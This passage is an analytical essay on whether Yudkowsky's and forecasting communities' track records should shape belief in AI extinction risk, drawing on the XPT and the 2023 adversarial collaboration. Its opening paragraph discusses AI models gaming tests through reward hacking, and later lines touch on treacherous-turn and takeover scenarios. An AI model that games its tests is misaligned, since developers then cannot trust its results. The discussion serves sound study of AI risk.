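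MIRI's claim that the hard part is getting an AI to care about human values is less specific than its expectation about language, because its writers didn't say how often or when a system that didn't care would misbehave. Barnett's criticism doesn't count against the claim, because he never argued that GPT-4 cared about human values. Even without MIRI's theory, people could have expected that rewarding a model for passing tests might weaken its respect for the rules. Models might cheat because of an ordinary training fault that developers can fix, or because developers don't know how to choose what a powerful system ends up pursuing. If it is an ordinary fault, the cheating should become rarer as companies learn to stop rewarding it. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacks, and the ones it finds have become more complex, which is modest evidence for MIRI's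 view.

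## What a mixed record says about whom to believe

Yudkowsky's early dates for AI were badly wrong, but he came out ahead in his bet with Christiano, and readers still disagree about who won his debate with Hanson. Anyone deciding how far to trust him, or the communities he helped start, has to work out what this record is evidence of. Rationalists and effective altruists argued about this in 2022, first over whether he had a forecasting record at all and then over what readers should do about it.

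### What counts as a record

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps saying that trouble is brewing, adds that nobody can time a recession, and takes credit whenever shares fall. Jotto999 wanted people to reserve the term "track record" for a decent number of clear, published forecasts with probabilities. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for slowly approaching views he had reached six years earlier, but he hadn't published a forecast that anyone could compare with theirs. He had said he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions". Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that nobody can know whether an untested intuition is stupid.

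Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a forecasting record. He thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but that outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus rather than to him or Yudkowsky. These opinions are compatible because Kokotajlo could examine his own reasons and most outsiders couldn't.

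Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had made a successful prediction. In April 2022, after Metaculus moved its date for a weak form of AGI about five years closer, he had asked what the forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would move again. It did so within a month. Eli Tyre, another commenter, pointed out that if the date had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it anyway. A user called artifex added that most Metaculus forecasters would have predicted the same thing, and personally gave 80% to another five-year shortening within three years. If Yudkowsky would have said 95%, his success beats that forecast by only 0.25 bits. (The date for the more general AI question later moved from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022, and then back to 2038.)

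Yudkowsky's defenders preferred to credit him for bold claims that later looked right. Kokotajlo recalled that when Yudkowsky was arguing that AGI mattered and might come soon, the usual alternatives were that it would never matter or was 50 to 100 years away. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this, but hindsight makes this kind of scoring unreliable. Zack Davis, who thought that Hanson had made at least one clearly false prediction, still warned that explaining why your view was "less surprised" by events is not much harder than rationalising the view in the first place. The conflicting verdicts on Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson support that warning. 1a3orn found only five fairly clear predictions in 700 pages and put Hanson slightly ahead, while Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's view looked better overall. Christiano also remarked that neither man "got at all concrete" about how quickly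 AI would take off.

Yudkowsky's bets were easier to score. Before the olympiad result, a commenter found two in a public registry, and Yudkowsky had lost both. In one, he had staked 1 unit against Gwern Branwen's 20. That is a good bet for anyone who gives the event he bet on more than a 4.8% chance, so the loss is weak evidence about his judgment.

Jotto999's standard is good for judging boasts but too strict for deciding whom to believe. Under it, Yudkowsky's failed forecast of a Singularity by 2020 would not count against him either, since one forecast is too small a sample. Nearly everyone else would also be left without a record that counts. A reviewer of *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* noted that few people in the rationalist community have a substantial record, and that the community still does far better than most. Readers will usually have to rely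 on a few dated claims and give less weight to the vague ones.

### Garfinkel's case for deferring less

A month after Jotto999's post, Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discussed how such a record should affect deference to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had recently published "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction as close to certain, and Garfinkel worried that it was frightening people who were largely taking Yudkowsky's word for it. Garfinkel put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

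Garfinkel granted that readers have two reasons to give Yudkowsky extra weight: Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else, and he developed many of the original arguments. But Yudkowsky had also made wrong predictions about nanotechnology and the date of AI, and had been confident in arguments that later turned out to have gaps. Garfinkel thought this record suggested a habit of holding dramatic views too confidently, and Yudkowsky's view of extinction was both dramatic and confident. Garfinkel judged that the reasons for doubt at least offset the reasons for extra weight, so readers should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

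Garfinkel's examples were cherry-picked, as he admitted, and this weakens them as evidence more than it may seem to. Suppose a good forecaster has a 20% chance of getting each bold claim wrong, a poor one has a 50% chance, and each has made 40 such claims. A critic looking for six misses will almost certainly find them in the poor forecaster's writing, but will also find them in the good one's about 84% of the time. Finding six misses therefore raises the odds that a forecaster is poor by a factor of only 1.2. If the critic had drawn six claims at random and all of them had been wrong, the factor would have been 2.5⁶, or about 244.

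What a forecaster got wrong can be informative even when the number of misses isn't. Garfinkel gave most weight to Yudkowsky's old belief about nanotechnology because it was so similar to Yudkowsky's belief about AI. One commenter compared this to digging up a school essay, and said he had once believed that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. The commenter was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading effective altruist. Garfinkel was not persuaded, because very few people of the age Yudkowsky was then start an organisation and devote years of work to such a belief.

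After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he had done too little to support his main claim about deference. He said he should have either defended it properly or presented the examples simply as some evidence of how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He explained that years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that some dramatic and mistaken belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He wrote down the examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were typical. A commenter replied that the two clearest examples both came from the same early stage. Garfinkel was willing to drop the example about coherence arguments, but still thought the record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

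### Good ideas and good probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he strongly rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and wrote in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that for such people "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Most people with clean records have them because they never made a big claim. Ngo thought deference is mainly useful for finding out which ideas to take seriously, since there are far too many for anyone to examine all of them.

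This is a good argument about ideas. A reader who looks into ten of somebody's proposals and finds nine worthless has lost a few evenings, and the tenth may be worth spending a career on. Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw years before others that an atomic bomb was possible and would endanger everyone, but also predicted that the Nazis would win the war. The commenter advised moving towards Yudkowsky's probabilities without adopting them, and so thinking that "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance is 99%.

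Ngo also noticed that people report different things when they state a probability. Some give the number their own reasoning leads to, while others first adjust it towards what everyone else thinks. The second group will usually look better calibrated, but a community that listens only to them may end up relying on people who are themselves deferring to others.

Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative and whether his credences deserve unusual weight are separate questions. Almost everyone in the community already took AI risk seriously, so the remaining question was whether the chance of extinction was nearer to 5% or 99%. He asked readers to imagine someone who, in 2020, gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and most people raised their own estimates, but nowhere near 50%. The early warning would have been useful,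 but others moving towards it would not show that 50% was a sensible estimate. The five years have since passed without such a war, so someone who said 5% would now be ahead by 0.9 bits on a logarithmic score.

He added that people can be early by being more confident than the evidence allows. It can also be hard to tell who was early. Branwen had credited Yudkowsky with founding AI safety as a field and described Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as derived from Yudkowsky's work. Another commenter replied with a mailing-list exchange from December 1998. In it, Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom told him that a highly intelligent AI might have no motive to act morally.

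The commenters also argued about Yudkowsky's claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (roughly, that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality) is an obvious fact. One of them, a former professional physicist, agreed with him and argued that if many-worlds is true, the most confident believers deserve the most credit. A critic replied that someone can be right and still overconfident, for example by claiming 99.99999% certainty when the evidence supports only 99.9%. Both are right in principle, but no experiment has settled whether many-worlds is true, so the claim can't yet count for or against Yudkowsky.

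### How much the numbers change decisions

Ngo thought that few decisions depend on the exact credence. He argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, a factor of two is small next to the other uncertainties in funding AI safety research. Rohin Shah disagreed and gave examples in which he and Yudkowsky differed by far more. Work to prevent extinction from a pandemic, for example, matters only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Someone who gives AI a 99.99% chance of doing so should value that work 10,000 times less than someone who ignores AI. Shah put the chance below 50%, so his discount was less than a factor of two. He also guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping a newcomer become a good researcher, while Shah himself would give it more than 50%.

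Shah's most extreme example was an imaginary organisation devoted to fixing Yudkowsky's health problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would consider it about 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work, whereas Shah himself would consider it 10 to 100 times less important than that work. The two valuations differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, but Shah had no source for the one he attributed to Yudkowsky, and Ngo found it wild and perhaps uncharitable.

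Ngo answered with a calculation of his own. He assumed that the organisation's value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few claims behind his research, and that Yudkowsky gives this a 90% chance and Ngo gives it 10%. A funder who trusted one of them completely would value the organisation nine times as highly under Yudkowsky's number as under Ngo's. But hardly anyone should trust either man completely. Ngo proposed halving Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, giving the result 30% of the weight and leaving 70% for everyone else, whom he assumed to share his own view:

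0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205.

Without any special deference to Yudkowsky, the figure would be about 0.1, so how much one defers to him changes the organisation's estimated value by a factor of two. Shah objected that this method compares people's chances of being right, when a funder needs to compare what different projects would achieve. The same method would make almost any two causes look nearly equal.

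Shah's objection is sound, but his pandemic example also fits what Ngo expected if a reader averages the two views. The table shows the results for a reader who splits her weight between a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone and a 50% chance.

| Weight on 99.99% | Combined chance that AI does not kill everyone | Reduction in the value of pandemic work, compared with the 50% view |
| --- | --- | --- |
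| 0% | 50% | None |
| 30% | 35% | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 5% | 10 times |
| 99% | 0.5% | 98 times |
| 100% | 0.01% | 5,000 times |

The enormous differences appear only when the reader hands over nearly all of her judgment. Garfinkel was writing for people at risk of doing that, especially newcomers, so for them the credences matter a great deal. For someone who gives Yudkowsky a third of her weight, they matter much less. (Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was about 95%, because he quoted 99.99% only for a world without "miracles". Adopting 95% outright would make pandemic work ten times less valuable than on the 50% view.)

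Ngo later suggested that a person should imagine the views she respects as members of a parliament who bargain over her decisions and each get their way on what they care about most. Yudkowsky's view might then determine a share of what promising new researchers read, but not control the pandemic budget. Shah replied that the number of votes each view gets would still matter a lot, since cutting one view's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources.

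### One person's record and a community's

People who cite Yudkowsky's record may be judging his probabilities, his ideas, the typical opinion of the community around him, or the methods it teaches. The few scored forecasts that test his probabilities suggest he was too confident about dates. His ideas have done much better, because many capable people, including some who began as sceptics, have examined and built on them. Testing the community's typical opinion would require polling its members, which nobody did for COVID-19, and testing its methods would require a control group.

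If members make up their own minds, Yudkowsky's misses are weak evidence about the community. Branwen dismissed Flare at the time, and Christiano has long disputed the forecast of a sudden takeoff. A critic who scores the whole community on Yudkowsky's forecasts for 2010 blames Branwen and Christiano for errors they didn't make.

That changes if members defer to him. Suppose 100 people estimate a probability, each typically off by 20 percentage points in a random direction. If they work independently, most of the errors cancel and the average is typically off by 2 points. If each of them moves halfway towards a leader who is no more accurate than they are, half of the leader's error stays in the average, which is now typically off by about 10 points. The average of the 100 estimates is then about as accurate as the average of four independent ones, and the leader's record becomes a fair guide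 to the group's.

Nobody has measured how much members defer. Garfinkel pointed to the strong reaction to "Death with Dignity", which contained few new arguments, but a commenter replied that Yudkowsky had, in the months and years before it, published hundreds of thousands of words on why alignment is hard. Another commenter saw a "deference cascade" in which people averaged one another's conclusions, weighted by seniority and upvotes. Effective altruists who had never read the Sequences said they had learned to use probabilities from Philip Tetlock, the economist Bryan Caplan or the statistician Nate Silver, and that Yudkowsky had played no part. Deference probably varies a good deal, and MIRI's staff and the newest members may well defer more than the rest.

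### Selective memory and shared sources

People remember vague predictions more easily when they come true than when they don't. If a writer drops 20 hints about the future and 10 turn out right, admirers who remember 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures will recall eight successes and two failures, and will believe that the writer is right four times out of five. When the forecaster Peter McCluskey defended Yudkowsky in the comments on Jotto999's post, he mentioned that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. McCluskey knew of no other attempt by Yudkowsky to time the market. The timing was impressive, but a worse trade would have been less likely to come up.

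Critics have the opposite bias. Christiano observed that it is easier to hold a lost bet against someone than to gloat about a win, and he suspected that their bet would make both him and Yudkowsky look worse. Such incentives discourage well-known people from making the clear forecasts that would settle the argument.

Shared sources can also make agreement look like confirmation. One commenter argued that readers who distrust Yudkowsky's record should remember Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who came to AI safety much later and reached similar conclusions. Somebody answered that a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky would be unlikely to get that job. If MIRI would have had a pessimistic director whether or not pessimism was justified, a reader learns almost nothing about the risk from the director's pessimism. The first commenter replied that Soares had worked out his views in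 detail, which is a good reason to read him but doesn't make his conclusion independent.

Branwen's defence of Yudkowsky has the same problem. He argued that the researchers whose surveys seemed to show a drift away from Yudkowsky's views wouldn't exist as a field without him, so their concern about AI should count heavily in his favour. Their concern does show his influence, but the more he shaped the field, the less independent support its agreement gives his views.

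Former sceptics are better evidence. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy publicly dismissed MIRI's concerns for years, partly because he assumed that AI experts had good answers to them. According to Branwen, he then moved to San Francisco, found that the experts had hardly thought about the question, and later oversaw millions of dollars in grants to MIRI and other safety groups. He still encountered Yudkowsky's arguments through the same community, but he had to abandon a public position, and he published his reasons for changing his mind.

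### What an unreliable advocate does to an argument

Suppose a reader has studied the direct arguments and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that Yudkowsky is very worried. If she thinks he is five times as likely to be this worried when the danger is real as when it isn't, her odds rise to 5 to 9, or about 36%. If she decides from his record that he would be equally worried either way, she stays at 10%. His worry should lower her estimate only if she thinks he is more likely to be this worried when the danger isn't real than when it is, and nothing in his record suggests that.

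An author's poor record can still affect how a reader treats an argument, because few people check every step of a long argument and they rely on the author for the steps they skip. Someone who had accepted the coherence argument because Yudkowsky found it forceful had good reason to revisit it after learning that he tends to overrate his arguments. Readers who had worked through it themselves only needed to know whether Shah's objection was correct. Garfinkel made a similar point about his own post, which he had written mainly for people who had read a little about AI risk and were unlikely to go much deeper. He wrote that the more people have studied the arguments, the less they should defer to anyone and the less anyone's record matters to them.

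## How far a record carries over to catastrophe claims

Every forecast scored so far was about something humanity survived. The defenders treat accuracy on those questions as a reason to believe estimates of human extinction. The strength of that reason depends on transfer, the extent to which accuracy on one kind of question is evidence of accuracy on another.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

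If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the people who predicted it. If humanity reaches 2100, that will be only weak evidence against someone who gave extinction a 25% chance, since he thought survival three times as likely. A forecaster who had said 1% would gain log₂(0.99/0.75), or 0.40 bits, on him, which is less than half of what Yudkowsky gained from the olympiad bet. Survival would be much stronger evidence against someone who had said 99%. The forecaster who said 1% would gain 6.6 bits on him, unless his 99% applied only if somebody built superintelligent AI and nobody did.

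Proper scoring rules also work poorly for extinction forecasts, because they encourage honesty only if forecasters receive their scores whatever happens. A forecaster who is scored only if people survive does best by saying 0%, even if she believes 50%. Likewise, a tally of extinction forecasts can be completed only if people survive, so it will rank the lowest estimates best, however large the danger was.

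A forecast can be very distant and still be checkable. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. Some participants in 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war over the next 100 years, and someone should be able to check those estimates in 2097. Survivors could also check a claim that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

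### The XPT's extinction estimates

Participants in the XPT forecast both kinds of event. An AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and AI extinction meant AI wiping people out or leaving fewer than 5,000 alive. The table gives the median estimates of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, taken from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

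| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. If humanity survives to 2100, that will be 0.04 bits of evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts', and it would take about 26 such results to make one bit.

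The estimates may also depend on the format in which forecasters were asked to answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds of the form "1 in X" gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. A commenter replied that even an effect of three orders of magnitude would completely change the results. Forecasters can test which format is more accurate only on questions that resolve, which excludes extinction.

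### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the XPT's participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' beliefs about risks by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and long-run estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result supports only a limited conclusion, because the institute has no long-run outcomes and could only compare short-run accuracy with opinions about the long run. If skill carries over strongly and the typical participant was badly wrong about extinction, the best short-run forecasters should have been less wrong, and their estimates should have differed from everyone else's. Their estimates didn't differ, so either skill doesn't carry over strongly, the typical estimate is about right, or the study was too small to find the difference.

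The last possibility is serious. Even if the analysis included all 169 participants, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Among 30 AI experts, chance correlations would often reach about 0.36. Luck in the short-run scores also makes a real link harder to see. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in them, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as only about 0.16. The null result is therefore decent evidence against a strong link but provides little evidence about a modest one.

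It also concerns overall accuracy. Most of the resolved questions were about subjects other than AI, such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so someone could score well while misjudging AI. The AI experts did better on questions about AI benchmarks and also gave higher estimates of AI risk, but the two groups could differ for many reasons.

Other accurate forecasters might also have given a different answer. A commenter on the institute's announcement of the tournament looked at the forecasters Scott Alexander had singled out for consistently strong results in his yearly contest. Samotsvety, the Metaculus community and possibly Peter Wildeford gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster did. The commenter warned that the sample was tiny and that someone who already held higher estimates was likely to notice the pattern.

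### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied more directly why capable people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views worked together to find out what would change their minds. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would move their estimates a lot. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

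| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
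| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group's median fell by a fifth, but the sceptics' arguments may have contributed little to the drop. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the groups well, because each could summarise the other's arguments.

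The sceptics and the worried participants gave nearly the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, and their estimates of serious harm over a thousand years were not far apart. The sceptics thought that AI would take much longer to go from outperforming people at most work to running the world, that killing everyone would remain difficult, and that society would respond to the danger in time. They also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried participants noted that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

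The worried participants were more willing than the sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the report thought this followed naturally from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs an argument for it, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade careful people with good records probably isn't strong enough to rely on.

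A participant then objected that these people had earned their records on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the worried group had records as good or better. The participant added that the institute had picked the sceptics because they disagreed. Their failure to change their minds is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure in a random sample of superforecasters. It is still some evidence, as one of the sceptical domain experts argued, because an honest sceptic who found flaws in his own argument during 80 hours of work could have raised his estimate by a few percentage points.

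The study's definition of existential catastrophe was also a problem. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy or population stays tiny for at least a million years, which is too long for any survivor to confirm. One commenter thought the definition captured only about a quarter of the expected existential catastrophe from an AI takeover. In most of the commenter's scenarios, the economy would boom and many people would live, but AI would hold all the power.

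### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock's long-range study is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether accuracy survives distance. He had asked experts and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and how likely various borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. These things change slowly, which gave the forecasters a sporting chance. (Nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead.)

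Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy declined on both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, and it declined faster on borders, where expertise gave no advantage even in the short run. This is encouraging for defenders of the communities' record because it suggests that people who know something useful about the next five years may also know something about the next 25, at least on the same subject.

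Tetlock and colleagues also considered how the scores would have changed if history had gone differently. The experts' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The judgment of who forecast better therefore depended partly on whether a catastrophe happened, and this problem is worse for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

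The study lists other limits: small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale, and little time for the forecasters to think. It also left out any variable that changes in less than about 5% of cases over 25 years, so its results don't cover events that have never happened.

Other evidence on long-range forecasting is thin. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for Open Philanthropy, looked at forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Most were too vague to judge or didn't state a confidence level. Open Philanthropy also notes that even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the agency measuring the quantity stops doing so.

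A blogger called niplav found almost no correlation between how far off an event was and how accurately people forecast it on two forecasting sites (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). The long-range questions may have been easier, though, since people probably write different kinds of questions about next month and next decade. Forecasts made long before a question's answer arrived were generally less accurate than those made closer to it.

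### The case against transfer

Forecasters improve partly by finding out that they were wrong, but they will never get that feedback about extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. After the XPT, Karger and colleagues suggested that people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. This would explain why strong believers in AI risk were extreme only in their long-run forecasts. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

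A more charitable explanation of that pattern is that someone who expects Bostrom's treacherous turn should make much the same forecasts for the next few years as everybody else. The XPT data fit a biased believer and a consistent one about equally well.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against using records in this way in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgment, and that none of these works for extinction by AI. Insurers can look at accidents involving similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small asteroid impacts they have seen to the rare large ones. Forecasters have compared AI extinction with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and fatal accidents,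 but these cases reveal little about whether people can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

Some critics imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. They argue that nobody should become more worried about aliens as a result, because skill at predicting elections has nothing to do with aliens. They also note that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave reasons much like those ordinary people give when they talk about superintelligence, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster. The participants' estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower.

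The alien example is persuasive because election results and alien landings have no causes in common. AI benchmarks and AI catastrophe share some causes, so although the example shows that a forecasting record may not carry over at all, it doesn't show that this is true for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

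That conclusion is too strong. The number of questions needed is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare, so luck on those questions hides the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, roughly 100,000 are enough under the logarithmic score, and if every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. Even fewer are needed to detect a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in a million. Each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave the right number gains log₂(1/0.99), or 0.0145 bits, over the one who said 1%, and after about 300 questions the odds in her favour reach 20 to 1.

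But 300 independent one-in-a-million events are hard to find, and most of them would be things like lightning strikes. A reader would still have to decide whether good judgment about lightning carries over to AI.

Their argument also undermines low estimates as much as high ones. A government that ignores every number still has to decide how much to spend on the danger, and ignoring the danger amounts to assuming that it is small. They do give separate reasons to think the published numbers are too high, such as that people who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to work on it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus replied that stating probabilities at least lets others track who predicts AI progress well. This is a good reason to state them, but it assumes that people who predict AI progress well are also somewhat better at predicting catastrophe.

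### The case for transfer

Some of what makes people accurate about elections and wars seems likely to help with any question, including those about AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises research on the tournaments that identified superforecasters. The best forecasters were more intelligent and more open-minded than the rest, spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. They also benefited from training in probability and from working in teams.

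However, the best forecasters also knew more about politics, and that part of their advantage is specific to the subject. Much of what an AI researcher knows about training runs is specific in the same way. A forecaster's habits might carry over to questions about extinction even if most of their knowledge does not. Another forecaster might have the relevant knowledge but poor habits.

Short-run and long-run forecasts can also come from the same view of how AI works. Someone who thinks larger models keep gaining new abilities will expect high benchmark scores soon and powerful AI fairly early. If the scores are high, a reader has reason to trust that view more, including what it implies about when powerful AI will arrive.

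Different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. Hadshar reports that after the XPT, the organisers asked participants to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. A good record of predicting AI progress is little help in judging the remaining difference.

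Catastrophe estimates also have steps that do resolve. The first two of Lifland's six steps are that people can build advanced AI and will have strong incentives to use it. If both prove true, his estimate rises from 35% to

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 51%.

If AI also turns out to be hard to align, and misaligned systems do enormous damage, the probability rises to 76%. A reader could then score Lifland on four of the six steps and would have to trust his judgment only on whether people could recover. This is the best argument that a forecasting record carries over to catastrophe claims, because it doesn't assume that skill in one subject carries over to another. But the steps most people are arguing about come late, and by the time they resolve it may be too late to act.

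### What transfer does to an estimate

Suppose a reader gives equal weight to two sources, one of which puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the other at 1%. Her own estimate is their average, 25.5%. The first source then does better on a set of short-run questions, by one bit. If accuracy on those questions carries over fully, she should give the first source twice the weight of the second:

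(2 × 50% + 1 × 1%) / 3 ≈ 33.7%.

If the record doesn't carry over at all, the weights stay equal and her estimate stays at 25.5%. If she thinks full transfer and no transfer are equally likely, her estimate is halfway between 25.5% and what it would be under full transfer.

| Short-run evidence for the first source | No transfer | Even chance of full transfer | Full transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
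| 2 to 1 (1 bit) | 25.5% | 29.6% | 33.7% |
| 5 to 1 (2.3 bits) | 25.5% | 33.7% | 41.8% |
| 20 to 1 (4.3 bits) | 25.5% | 36.6% | 47.7% |

The evidence so far favours the AI experts over the superforecasters by perhaps 3 or 5 to 1. At those odds, her view of whether the record carries over to catastrophe claims matters about as much as the record itself. In this example, a 5 to 1 record with an even chance of carrying over has the same effect as a 2 to 1 record that carries over fully.

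She can't learn from a longer record how far short-run skill carries over to catastrophe claims. A source that is reliable on everything and one that is reliable only on short-run questions are equally likely to forecast next year's benchmarks correctly, so a success isn't evidence for either theory over the other. Suppose she begins with the beliefs in the middle column of the next table, and then sees a record that is 20 times as likely from a source with short-run skill as from one without it.

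| What the source is like | Before the record | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable on everything | 20% | 32% |
| Reliable only on short-run questions | 40% | 65% |
| Not reliable | 40% | 3% |

The record raises her confidence that the source is reliable about extinction from 20% to 32%, because it nearly rules out that the source has no skill at all. But she still thinks it twice as likely that the source is reliable only on short-run questions. Even a perfect record on a million benchmarks could raise her confidence about extinction only to 33%.

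The same limit applies to critics. A source with a terrible short-run record may be unreliable on everything, or it may be bad at dates but good at seeing where a technology eventually leads. We can't tell which from its failed forecasts, so a critic who wants to dismiss its view of extinction also needs some other reason to think the fault carries over.

Some decisions don't depend on how far a forecasting record carries over to catastrophe claims. Hadshar and her colleagues found that both experts and superforecasters in the XPT would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 to be divided among risks to humanity. In the 2023 collaboration, one sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

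### What forecasters can still check

Conditional forecasts can provide some accountability before 2100. A forecaster says in advance how her estimate will change if a particular event happens. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a worried participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. The participant will lower the risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. Others can later check whether the event happened and whether the participant changed the estimate as promised, but not whether 6.2% was the right estimate.

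Tetlock and colleagues propose that people stake their reputations on such promises, with a public scorecard of who keeps them. This would expose people who explain away every result. It would also have helped with several disputes in the communities' record, where both sides decided what their views had predicted only after seeing the outcome.

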